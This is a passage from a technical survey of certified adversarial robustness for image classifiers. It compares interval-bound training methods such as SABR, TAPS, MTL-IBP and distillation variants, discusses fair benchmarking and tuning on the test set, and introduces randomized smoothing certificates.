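Their measurements on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 match this account. Under interval bounds, 1.2% of ReLUs were unstable in the network trained with IBP, 3.7% in the one trained with SABR and 65.5% in an adversarially trained one. SABR therefore keeps most of the stability that helps a verifier. It also conflicts less with accuracy than IBP does. The average cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the clean loss was 0.81 for SABR and 0.56 for IBP (1 means the gradients point in the same direction).

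At 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for IBP. At 8/255, SABR had higher clean accuracy than IBP (52.4% versus 48.9%), but their certified accuracy was nearly the same (35.1% versus 35.0%).

These gains depend on the verifier. Müller and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with λ between 0.0125 and 1 and certified each one with interval bounds, a linear relaxation, and branch and bound. At λ = 1, which is plain IBP, all three verifiers certified nearly the same share of images. As λ decreased, the share certified by interval bounds fell quickly, even though training used those bounds. The linear relaxation lost precision more slowly, but it did not certify more images as the networks became more accurate. Branch and bound certified more images at first, but its share also fell once λ became very small.

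### Intervals in the early layers, attacks in the later ones

Interval errors accumulate with depth, so another way to reduce them is to stop propagating intervals partway through the network. COLT (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) bounds the early layers with a linear relaxation, then searches the resulting region for an attack on the later layers. The early layers get no gradient from that attack, so COLT trains the network in stages, moving the split one step at a time. *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that a four-layer network takes almost two days to train this way. It introduces TAPS, which trains both parts together.

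TAPS first propagates intervals from the full input region to a chosen layer, which gives a box containing every activation the region can produce there. For each rival class, it then runs a separate PGD attack inside this box to search for the activations that lower that class's margin the most, and it computes cross-entropy from the resulting margins. The interval step can overestimate the robust loss because the box also contains activations that no allowed input produces, while the attack can underestimate it because it may miss the worst point in the box. These errors partly cancel, so the TAPS loss can be above or below the robust loss.

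The two-neuron example is too shallow to benefit from combining an attack with bounds. In the box after the hidden layer, h_1 ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and h_2 from 0.1 to 0.5. An attack inside the box finds the corner with margin 0.0, which is also the IBP bound. Suppose the network has a second hidden layer, with k_1 = ReLU(h_1 + h_2), k_2 = ReLU(h_1 − h_2) and margin k_1 − k_2. Interval propagation through both layers gives ranges of 0.6 to 1.4 for k_1 and 0 to 0.8 for k_2, so the margin bound is −0.2. But the margin equals 2h_2 everywhere in the box, so the attack finds a minimum of 0.2, which here is also the true worst case. Replacing the second interval step with an attack removes the error from treating k_1 and k_2 as independent.

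Joint training needs a gradient that passes from the attack back to the limits of the box. Let these limits be l_i and u_i for neuron i, and let the attack end at the value a_i. The ordinary derivative of a_i with respect to l_i is not well defined, so Mao and colleagues substitute

max(0, 1 − (a_i − l_i) / (c(u_i − l_i))), with c = 0.5.

The derivative of the attack's endpoint with respect to the lower limit is set to 1 if the attack ends at that limit, and it falls to 0 at the middle of the interval. The same rule applies in mirror image to the upper limit. When the attack ends at a limit, the optimiser can therefore improve the margin by moving that limit. With c = 0, only attacks that end exactly at a limit would pass on a gradient, and this setting gave less accurate networks in the paper's experiments.

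Using a separate attack for each rival class also matters, because the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy can leave the image correctly classified even when another perturbation would make a rival class outscore the correct one. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, with one ReLU layer after the split, training with a single attack gave only 31.5% clean accuracy, while training with one attack per rival class gave 97.9% clean and 93.6% certified accuracy.

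TAPS estimates the robust loss very closely. Mao and colleagues compared several estimates for a small MNIST network with the exact worst-case loss, which they computed with a mixed-integer program. SABR's average error was about a sixth of IBP's, and TAPS's was about a fifth of SABR's. But minimising the TAPS loss alone did not produce certifiable networks, so Mao and colleagues multiply it by the IBP loss and adjust how much each contributes to the gradient. The table gives their results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3.

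| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Verification time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP alone | 97.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 2.3 s |
| Product, TAPS gradient weighted 5 to 1 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 6.9 s |
| Product, TAPS gradient weighted 20 to 1 | 98.8% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS alone | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817.1 s |

The last two rows cover only the images that the verifier could process in two days, so their scores are less precise. Even so, certified accuracy clearly falls sharply while accuracy under attack barely changes. The IBP factor produces the tight intervals that verification needs.

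TAPS relaxes only the later layers, whereas SABR starts with a smaller box. STAPS combines them by propagating SABR's small box through the early layers and running the attack from the resulting box. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, STAPS raised clean accuracy from 75.1% with TAPS to 79.8%, and certified accuracy from 61.6% to 63.0%.

### Mixing margins or losses directly

Much simpler combinations turned out to work about as well. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, argue that a method mainly needs a single adjustable parameter that spans the whole range between the two losses. They call a family of losses L_α expressive if it meets these conditions:

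- For every α from 0 to 1, L_α is at least the adversarial loss and at most the verified loss.
- L_0 equals the adversarial loss and L_1 equals the verified loss.
- L_α changes continuously with α and increases as α does.

They prove that SABR meets all three with λ as the parameter. They also propose three new losses, each of which needs only one attack and one pass of interval bounds. Write z_j for the margin over rival j at the attack point and m_j for the interval bound on that margin. CC-IBP, named after convex combinations, mixes the margins before computing the loss:

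L_CC = log(1 + Σ_j exp(−[(1 − α)z_j + αm_j])).

Unlike the average in CROWN-IBP, this mixture is not a sound bound, because one of its two numbers comes from an attack. MTL-IBP, named after multi-task learning, mixes the losses instead:

L_MTL = (1 − α) · adversarial loss + α · verified loss.

Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses, which amounts to

L_Exp = (adversarial loss)^(1−α) · (verified loss)^α.

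In the two-neuron example, the attack margin is 0.2 and the interval bound is 0.0. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP has a mixed margin of 0.1 and a loss of 0.644, the same as SABR with a half-size box. The two methods agree for every α here because both hidden units stay active, so SABR's bound rises linearly as the box shrinks. MTL-IBP averages the attack loss of 0.598 and the interval-bound loss of 0.693 to get 0.646. Its loss is never below CC-IBP's because cross-entropy is convex, so the loss at an average margin is at most the average of the losses. Exp-IBP has a loss of 0.644, which never exceeds MTL-IBP's because a weighted geometric mean is at most the arithmetic mean with the same weights.

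The differences are much larger when the bounds are loose. With two classes, an attack margin of 5, an interval bound of −20 and α = 0.01, CC-IBP has a mixed margin of 4.75 and a loss of 0.009. The loss is 0.207 for MTL-IBP and 0.007 for Exp-IBP. In MTL-IBP, the gradient with respect to the interval bound has size 0.01, since the logistic gradient at −20 is almost exactly 1. In CC-IBP, this gradient has the additional factor 1 − p at the mixed margin of 4.75, which makes it more than a hundred times smaller, so the bounds have much less influence on training at the same α.

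The best settings De Palma and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. At a radius of 2/255, the best trade-offs were around α = 0.01 for CC-IBP, between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP, and close to 0.1 for Exp-IBP. At 8/255, all three worked best near 0.5. Branch and bound is less effective at large radii, so the network needs tighter intervals before branching starts. In general, clean accuracy fell steadily as α increased, while certified accuracy under branch and bound could rise and then fall.

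With careful tuning, the form of the mixture made little difference. At 2/255, the three losses reached clean accuracies between 80.1% and 80.6% and certified accuracies between 61.7% and 63.8%. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, they certified 26.1% to 26.4% of images, compared with an earlier best of 22.2%. De Palma and colleagues then retuned SABR on TinyImageNet and ImageNet64 and found that it performed about as well as the new losses. Much of the apparent progress since SABR was therefore due to tuning. They chose settings on the test images, as was common in this research, so all these scores are somewhat optimistic. (How the methods rank under equal tuning is the subject of the next section.)

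### A closer estimate is not always a better objective

Müller et al. and Mao et al. explained their results partly by how closely their losses match the robust loss. De Palma et al. tested this explanation by training CIFAR-10 networks with CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR at several values of α and evaluating them on held-out images. The exact robust loss would have taken too long to compute, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each margin and used the resulting upper bound. For each network, they compared this value with the training loss on 100 images. They defined the best network as the one with the lowest sum of clean loss and branch-and-bound loss.

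The network whose training loss most closely matched the branch-and-bound value was often not the best one. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, training losses above that value gave better results. These losses also overestimated the robust loss, because the branch-and-bound value is never below it. At 8/255, the best networks had training losses below the branch-and-bound value.

The evidence at 2/255 is more informative because the direction of the error is certain, whereas at 8/255 a training loss could be below the branch-and-bound value and still be close to the true robust loss. The TAPS results are consistent with this evidence, since the most precise estimate gave almost uncertifiable networks when used alone. The robust loss measures a network's worst-case behavior, but certified accuracy also depends on how hard that behavior is to verify. A training loss that overestimates the robust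 loss can therefore be useful if the excess comes from loose intervals, because reducing that excess makes verification easier.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Networks trained with mixed losses are still less accurate than adversarially trained ones. Two methods from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy through knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. Both use an adversarially trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. Verifiers can prove very little about such teachers, so the student needs its own loss on provable bounds.

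De Palma trains the student to match the teacher's features, which are the activations just before the last affine layer. Let h(x) be the student's features and t the teacher's features at the unperturbed image. The ideal loss would be the largest squared distance under any allowed perturbation:

max_(δ∈S) ‖h(x + δ) − t‖².

This has the same difficulty as the robust loss, and the same two approximations. Evaluating the distance at an attack point gives a lower bound. For an upper bound, interval propagation supplies limits l_i and u_i for each student feature. The point of an interval farthest from t_i is always one of its ends, so the distance is at most

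Σ_i max{ (l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)² }.

Suppose the teacher's features are (0.8, 0.2) in the two-neuron example. At the attack point, the student's features are (0.6, 0.4), which gives a squared distance of 0.08. The student's feature intervals, [0.5, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.5], give an upper bound of 0.18 on this distance. The true maximum is 0.10, at a corner that this attack misses because it is designed to lower the margin rather than to move the features.

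De Palma's method, CC-Dist, interpolates between the two bounds as CC-IBP does, replacing each interval limit with a mixture of that limit and the feature at the attack point, weighted by α. With α = 0.5, the intervals shrink to 0.55–0.75 and 0.25–0.45, and the loss is 0.125. CC-Dist adds this term to the CC-IBP loss with the same α and a weight of 5 divided by the number of features. Raising α shifts the student from imitating the teacher mainly at attack points to keeping its whole feature interval close to the teacher's features.

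The table compares averages over six training runs with and without distillation.

| Dataset and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, CC-Dist | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8% | 81.6% | 63.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1% | 55.2% | 34.9% | 35.1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3% | 43.9% | 26.5% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4% | 28.6% | 13.6% | 14.1% |

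Both scores improve clearly everywhere except at 8/255, where only the gain in clean accuracy exceeds the variation between runs. De Palma also applied distillation to SABR, MTL-IBP and IBP-R. At the smaller radii, it raised clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points but clearly raised certified accuracy only for MTL-IBP. At 8/255, neither SABR nor MTL-IBP benefited clearly. De Palma suggests this is because the teacher is much less similar to the student at that radius. A teacher without adversarial training gave worse results.

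Melis and colleagues match the output probabilities instead of the features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) · KL(P_t(x) ‖ P_s(x_adv)) + α · verified loss,

where P_t(x) contains the teacher's probabilities on the clean image and P_s(x_adv) the student's at the attack point. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_i p_i log(p_i/q_i), which is zero when two distributions p and q are the same and positive otherwise.

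For a fixed attack point, the gradient of the first term with respect to the student's logits is P_s(x_adv) − P_t(x). Ordinary adversarial training uses the one-hot label in place of P_t(x), so its loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. With a teacher, the best margin between two classes is finite and equals the logarithm of the ratio of their teacher probabilities. If the teacher gives the chicken picture probabilities of 0.69 for chicken and 0.21 for cat, the target margin is about 1.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target may make the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds.

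AD-CERT is not strictly an expressive loss, because its first term can exceed the robust loss. If the teacher is confidently wrong about an image, the divergence is large even for a student that is correct and robust. AD-CERT still reached 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35.8% at 8/255 and 28.2% on TinyImageNet, each 0.3 to 0.5 points above the best earlier result for a ReLU network in the paper's comparison. Its clean accuracy was lower than CC-Dist's, at 79.2% compared with 81.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

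Melis and colleagues also trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings. At 2/255, CC-Dist certified 59.8% of images and AD-CERT certified 65.2%. This gap probably overstates the difference between the two objectives, because the settings were chosen for AD-CERT and De Palma's own version of CC-Dist had certified 64.6%. Melis and colleagues accept that further tuning might narrow the gap.

A separate experiment without interval bounds shows why both methods use attack points. A student that imitated the teacher only on clean images kept the teacher's clean accuracy but not its robustness. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the teacher's accuracy was 42.5% and the student's was 0.5%. A student that imitated the teacher's clean probabilities at attacked inputs reached 41.6%.

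### Bounds as an aid to adversarial training

Interval bounds can also help when the network won't be certified. Adversarial training with many PGD steps is slow, so researchers often use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate under the one-step attack but its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero. A single step finds a strong attack only if the loss is close to linear within the region, and the loss of these networks is no longer close to linear there.

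De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether a penalty on interval bounds prevents the collapse in accuracy under multi-step attacks. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. With FGSM alone, this accuracy collapsed about halfway through training at a radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding interval bounds through MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP prevented the collapse at both radii.

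They also designed a penalty called ForwAbs, which takes one forward pass, about half the computation of IBP. It starts with an interval width of 2ε for every input and multiplies by the absolute weights of each layer in turn, ignoring the ReLUs. The result is never smaller than the IBP width, and the two are equal if all ReLUs are active. In the two-neuron example, both hidden units have a width of 0.4 and the margin has a width of 0.8, as with IBP. ForwAbs also prevented catastrophic overfitting at both radii.

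The form of the mixture matters more in this setting than in certified training, because the network is deeper and there is no warm-up to keep the intervals small. Suppose the verified loss starts at 20,000. With α = 0.1, it adds 2,000 to the MTL-IBP loss but multiplies the Exp-IBP loss by only 20,000^0.1, or about 2.7. When De Palma and colleagues tuned both losses for certification at 8/255, interval bounds certified almost 20% of images after training with Exp-IBP and practically none after training with MTL-IBP.

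Preventing the collapse can reduce robustness somewhat. With FGSM at 8/255, Exp-IBP avoided the collapse only at settings that forced the intervals to be very tight, and the resulting network was less robust to attacks than those trained with MTL-IBP or ForwAbs. The benefit is clearer at large radii. When De Palma and colleagues combined these methods with a noisier one-step attack at 24/255, the networks trained faster and were more accurate under AutoAttack than one trained with five PGD steps. On shallower networks with longer schedules, even plain IBP gave better empirical robustness than training with ten PGD steps at large radii on CIFAR-10.

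## How the bound-based methods compare under fair tuning

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method with scores copied from earlier papers, because retraining and verifying every competitor takes too much computation. The copied scores often come from different verifiers, time limits and training schedules, and many are the best of three runs. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Some of the reported progress may therefore come from tuning instead of better objectives.

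### One library and one schedule

Mao and colleagues built CTBench, a software library that trains the main methods with the same seven-layer network and, for each dataset and radius, the same schedule. For each method, they searched a small grid of settings for the highest certified accuracy, with clean accuracy secondary. Their verifier first used bounds that are quick to compute, then branch and bound, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

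Mao and colleagues also corrected faults in existing code. In some implementations, the batch normalisation statistics changed between the clean loss and the robust loss within a single training step, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. This prevented training on a mixture of both. Networks trained with published settings often overfitted the training images, which Mao and colleagues countered by retuning a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

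The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. For comparison, ordinary training of the same network gives 91.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.0% on TinyImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% / 57.1% | 48.3% / 32.6% | 28.4% / 22.1% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
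| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |

At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP, which mix attacks with bounds, clearly beat the two methods that use bounds alone. At 8/255, all four certified accuracies are between 32.6% and 35.4%, and those of IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP differ by at most 0.13 points, or 13 test images. Over three random seeds, these three methods averaged 35.0%, 35.0% and 35.2%, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the differences are too small to rank them by certified accuracy. However, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is almost six points higher than IBP's.

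Retuning helped the older methods more at a radius of 2/255. IBP's certified accuracy rose from a published 52.9% to 56.0%, while MTL-IBP's rose from 63.2% to 64.4%. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, IBP improved from 93.1% to 93.8%, which cut the best method's lead from 0.5 points to 0.15. Most of that improvement seems to come from tuning, since IBP's published settings gave only 93.2% in the corrected code. Mao and colleagues caution that the effects of tuning and of correcting the code are hard to separate in general, because the corrected code allows settings the old code did not.

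Networks trained with these methods have similar scores and mostly succeed and fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared networks from six certified training methods on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255. The verifier certified 2,268 images on all six networks and 5,206 on none. If the networks failed independently, the expected numbers would be 18 and 766. Some images therefore seem hard for this whole family of methods. But the verifier certified 48% of the images on at least one network, so the shared failures do not fully explain why each method stops near 35%.

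### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single score per method doesn't show how the method balances clean and certified accuracy. For CROWN-IBP at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues had reported 71.5% clean and 54.0% certified accuracy, while CTBench reports 67.6% and 57.1%. Neither network is better on both scores, so the choice between them depends on how much a user values each.

One network Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean and certified accuracy and better on one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks dominate. For example, Kaulen and colleagues list three SABR networks from the front at 2/255, with clean and certified accuracies of 83.1% and 60.0%, 82.0% and 64.1%, and 79.9% and 64.5%. The second network gains about four points of certified accuracy over the first and loses about one point of clean accuracy. The third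 gains only 0.4 points of certified accuracy over the second and loses about two points of clean accuracy.

Kaulen and colleagues searched for the front of each method in four steps:

1. They trained 100 networks in each of three independent runs. The first ten in each run used random settings. After that, a statistical model predicted both scores for untried settings, and the search chose the settings with the greatest expected improvement to the front.
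2. They estimated each network's certified accuracy with cheap interval and linear bounds, since exact verification of every network would take too long.
3. They merged the three runs into one front and kept one network from each group with nearly identical scores.
4. They ran α,β-CROWN on the remaining networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, and used the results to determine the final front.

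The search also avoided extreme trade-offs. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it looked only for networks with at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

The fast bounds substitute for exact verification better in some cases than in others. Kaulen and colleagues compared the rankings of the networks on each front under fast and exact verification. The rank correlation (1 means identical order) was at least 0.84 for every method on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. In the latter case, the search may have discarded networks that would have ranked highly under branch and bound.

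The next table shows the two ends of each front, again as clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.3% / 54.3% | 69.2% / 56.0% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.5% / 54.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
| | SABR | 83.1% / 60.0% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.5% / 62.8% | 79.1% / 64.6% |
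| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.2% / 28.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 61.4% / 28.7% | 49.7% / 34.8% |
| | SABR | 59.1% / 28.7% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.8% / 32.6% | 51.9% / 35.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.2% / 20.8% | 31.9% / 21.8% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.4% / 20.7% | 30.8% / 22.2% |
| | SABR | 42.3% / 23.1% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.8% / 30.5% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

Even CTBench reported results well below what the older methods can reach. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues improved on its CROWN-IBP result by almost four points of certified accuracy and almost nine of clean accuracy. Part of this gain comes from a change to the method, because they left out loss fusion after finding that it generally lowered performance on CIFAR-10. Newer methods also improved. On TinyImageNet, one SABR network reached 42.1% clean and 27.4% certified accuracy, compared with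 30.6% and 21.0% in CTBench.

At the two smaller radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front of all methods. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that SABR is better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. The evidence is clear on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is only 0.1 points above SABR's, well within the half point that Kaulen and colleagues allow for random variation between training runs. The evidence for SABR's advantage in clean accuracy is stronger, because its network with 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy beats the MTL-IBP network with the highest clean accuracy on both scores.

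Melis and colleagues reported 28.2% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet for their newer distillation method, AD-CERT, and compared it with the CTBench figure of 27.7% for MTL-IBP. After the longer search, MTL-IBP reaches 30.7% certified accuracy with nearly the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT. AD-CERT might improve just as much with such a search, but the published comparison cannot separate the benefit of distillation from that of tuning.

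### The stall at 8/255

All four methods contribute to the combined front on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and their best certified accuracies differ by only one point. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled. The best plain IBP run of Shi and colleagues certified 35.0% of the images in 2021, and AD-CERT reached 35.8% in 2026. Clean accuracy at this level of certified accuracy rose from about 49% to 54%. But Kaulen and colleagues found an IBP network with 52.6% clean and 35.1% certified accuracy, so tuning IBP better provides most of that gain.

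Verification results suggest a reason. De Palma and colleagues certified their MTL-IBP networks with both interval bounds and branch and bound. At 2/255, interval bounds certified none of the images, while branch and bound certified 63.2%. At 8/255, they certified 34.6% and 35.4%, respectively. Branch and bound adds less than one percentage point at the larger radius, so the mixed losses gain little there from leaving more of the proof to the verifier.

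The stall applies to ReLU networks trained on interval bounds. SortNet, a different architecture that cannot amplify an ℓ∞ change in its input, reaches 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255. At the smaller radii, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.9% on CIFAR-10 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet, much lower than MTL-IBP's.

### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues note that researchers in this field commonly choose their settings on the same test images they use for the final score. They did the same in their main comparison, to match earlier work. This inflates scores because the network that scores highest in a large search probably did so partly by chance. If 100 configurations are equally good and their measured certified accuracies vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest score will be about 0.75 points too high on average.

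To measure the effect of tuning on the test set, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a random 20% of the training images as a validation set and evaluated the resulting networks on the test set. At 2/255, the fronts tuned on the test set strictly dominated those tuned on held-out images for all four methods, and at 8/255 they did so almost everywhere. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods generalise. Some of the gap may reflect the smaller training set, if the final networks were trained without the 10,000 validation images.

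An earlier experiment by De Palma and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They chose α for CC-IBP on held-out images and then retrained the network on the full training set. At 2/255, it reached 80.0% clean and 63.7% certified accuracy on the test set, compared with 80.1% and 63.8% for the version tuned on test images. The results at 8/255 were similarly close. But they chose among only five values of α and kept the other settings from their test-set tuning, so luck could affect the comparison far less than in a search over a dozen or more settings.

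Tuning on the test set probably distorts the absolute scores more than the ranking, since every method benefits. Methods with more adjustable settings may benefit more, which would slightly favour SABR and MTL-IBP over plain IBP.

### The settings that matter most

Kaulen and colleagues also estimated how much each setting contributed to the variation in each score. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight κ on the clean loss was among the most important. Later work had often dropped the clean loss, but the search selected settings that included it. By their formula for κ, the final weight on the clean loss at 2/255 was about 0.89 for the IBP network with the highest clean accuracy and about 0.18 for the one with the highest certified accuracy. At 8/255, the corresponding weights were 0.72 and 0.46. The CTBench grid allowed at most 0.3, which helps explain why its IBP networks had lower clean accuracy.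 Using the same grid for every method can therefore still be unfair if the grid excludes the best settings for some of them.

For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best values of β, the final weight on the linear bounds, were between 0.87 and 1 at a radius of 2/255 and close to zero at 8/255. This agrees with the earlier evidence that tighter bounds help training at small radii but not at large ones.

The relative box size λ strongly affected SABR, as α did MTL-IBP. In the networks listed for CIFAR-10, λ ranged from 0.01 to 0.03 at 2/255 and from 0.3 to 0.5 at 8/255, while α ranged from 0.001 to 0.002 at 2/255 and from 0.2 to 0.5 at 8/255. The search capped both settings at 0.5, and the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 used a λ of 0.5. CTBench used a λ of 0.7 at 8/255 and certified slightly more images, so the cap may have limited SABR's certified accuracy.

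The training radius was another important setting. SABR's best networks at 2/255 were trained with radii 1.1 to 1.5 times the test radius, and with attacks that searched an even larger region. For IBP at 8/255 and on TinyImageNet, a larger training radius generally raised certified accuracy.

Varying only one setting can work well if the others are already good. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 and kept all other settings at those of De Palma and colleagues. The resulting front was about as good as the one from the full search at 8/255 and somewhat worse at 2/255. This approach depends on the earlier manual tuning, which would not exist for a new method or dataset.

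### The cost of verification

Exact verification can take far longer than training. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search took 237 hours and verification of the selected networks took 1,311 hours. Kaulen and colleagues cut verification to 208 hours by lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, and still identified the same front. For SABR, verification time fell from 1,585 to 227 hours. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds, which roughly halved verification time.

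Longer verification time limits raise the certified accuracy of most networks but rarely change which ones are on the front. A short limit is therefore enough for choosing settings, and a long one is useful mainly for the final score. Cutting the number of training trials did more harm. Fifty trials per run usually gave a good approximation, but some important improvements appeared only after 75. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers design methods with fast verification in mind instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

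### Interpreting a single certified accuracy

Tuning on the test images makes the result a less reliable estimate of certified accuracy on new images, but the proofs behind it remain valid.

The score also depends on the verifier. On CTBench's MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, interval bounds certify 0.6% of the images, CROWN-IBP 23.3% and branch and bound 64.4%. For the IBP network, the figures are 54.2%, 54.6% and 56.0%, so the faster verifiers would make IBP look far better than MTL-IBP. The choice between good branch-and-bound tools matters much less. When Mao and colleagues compared two of them at 2/255, only 15 of 10,000 images were certified by one tool but not the other.

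A higher score is evidence for a better training objective only if the methods were verified and tuned comparably, clean accuracy did not fall, and the difference exceeds the variation between training runs. MTL-IBP's lead of more than eight points over IBP at 2/255 meets these conditions in both studies, but AD-CERT's lead of 0.4 points over the CTBench result for MTL-IBP at 8/255 does not meet them all.

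## Randomized smoothing: the certificate and training with noise

The methods described so far need a network that a verifier can analyse layer by layer, which has limited them to small networks and small images. Randomized smoothing avoids this analysis by returning the network's most frequent prediction on noisy copies of the input. The proof of robustness relies on a property of the noise and assumes nothing about the network, so the method works with networks of any size or architecture. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported 49% certified accuracy within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on a sample of 500 full-resolution ImageNet images, at a time when no other certified defence worked at that scale.

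### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the base classifier, and let e be Gaussian noise that adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every input coordinate. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return under this noise:

g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + e) = c ).

Write p_A for the probability of the most likely class A at x, and p_B for the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A at every x + δ with

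‖δ‖₂ < R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The proof finds the worst base classifier that is consistent with p_A and p_B. Fix a perturbation δ. The noisy copies follow a Gaussian centred at x before the attack and one centred at x + δ after it. At a point z, the second density divided by the first is

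exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which grows as z moves in the direction of δ. The region where f returns A has probability p_A under the first Gaussian. Its probability under the second is lowest if it consists of the points with the smallest ratios, because exchanging any part of that region for an equally probable part outside it can only raise the second probability. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing. The points with the smallest ratios form a half-space, which contains every z with δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A). The attack raises the mean of δ·(z − x) from 0 to ‖δ‖² and leaves its standard deviation at σ‖δ‖, so the probability of A is still at least

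Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The probability of any other class rises to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ ), by the same argument in reverse. Class A remains the most probable class as long as the lower bound on its probability exceeds this upper bound, which gives the radius R.

The calculation also shows that Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, however steep f is. Smoothing therefore gives any network a known Lipschitz constant on this scale. (A later section covers networks with such a limit built in.)

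In practice, researchers usually replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 this gives:

| p_A | Certified radius | Lowest possible p_A after a change of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.98 |

No proof that uses only p_A and p_B can give a larger radius, because for any δ longer than this radius, the half-space classifier has exactly these probabilities and its smoothed prediction changes. For a particular network, the formula can still be very conservative. For example, with one input coordinate and σ = 1, suppose f returns class 1 outside the interval from −0.67 to 0.67 and class 2 inside it. Noise centred at 0 falls outside the interval with probability 0.503, and noise centred anywhere else does so with higher probability. The smoothed classifier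 therefore returns class 1 everywhere, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.007 at 0.

### Certification by sampling

There is no practical way to compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Selection: run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Counting: run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
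3. Confidence bound: compute a lower bound on the candidate's probability that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α = 0.001. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which inverts the binomial distribution, guarantees this for any number of copies.
4. Decision: if the bound is above 1/2, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

A wrong candidate does not invalidate the guarantee. Its true probability is at most 1/2, so the lower bound exceeds 1/2 with probability at most α. Otherwise, the procedure abstains.

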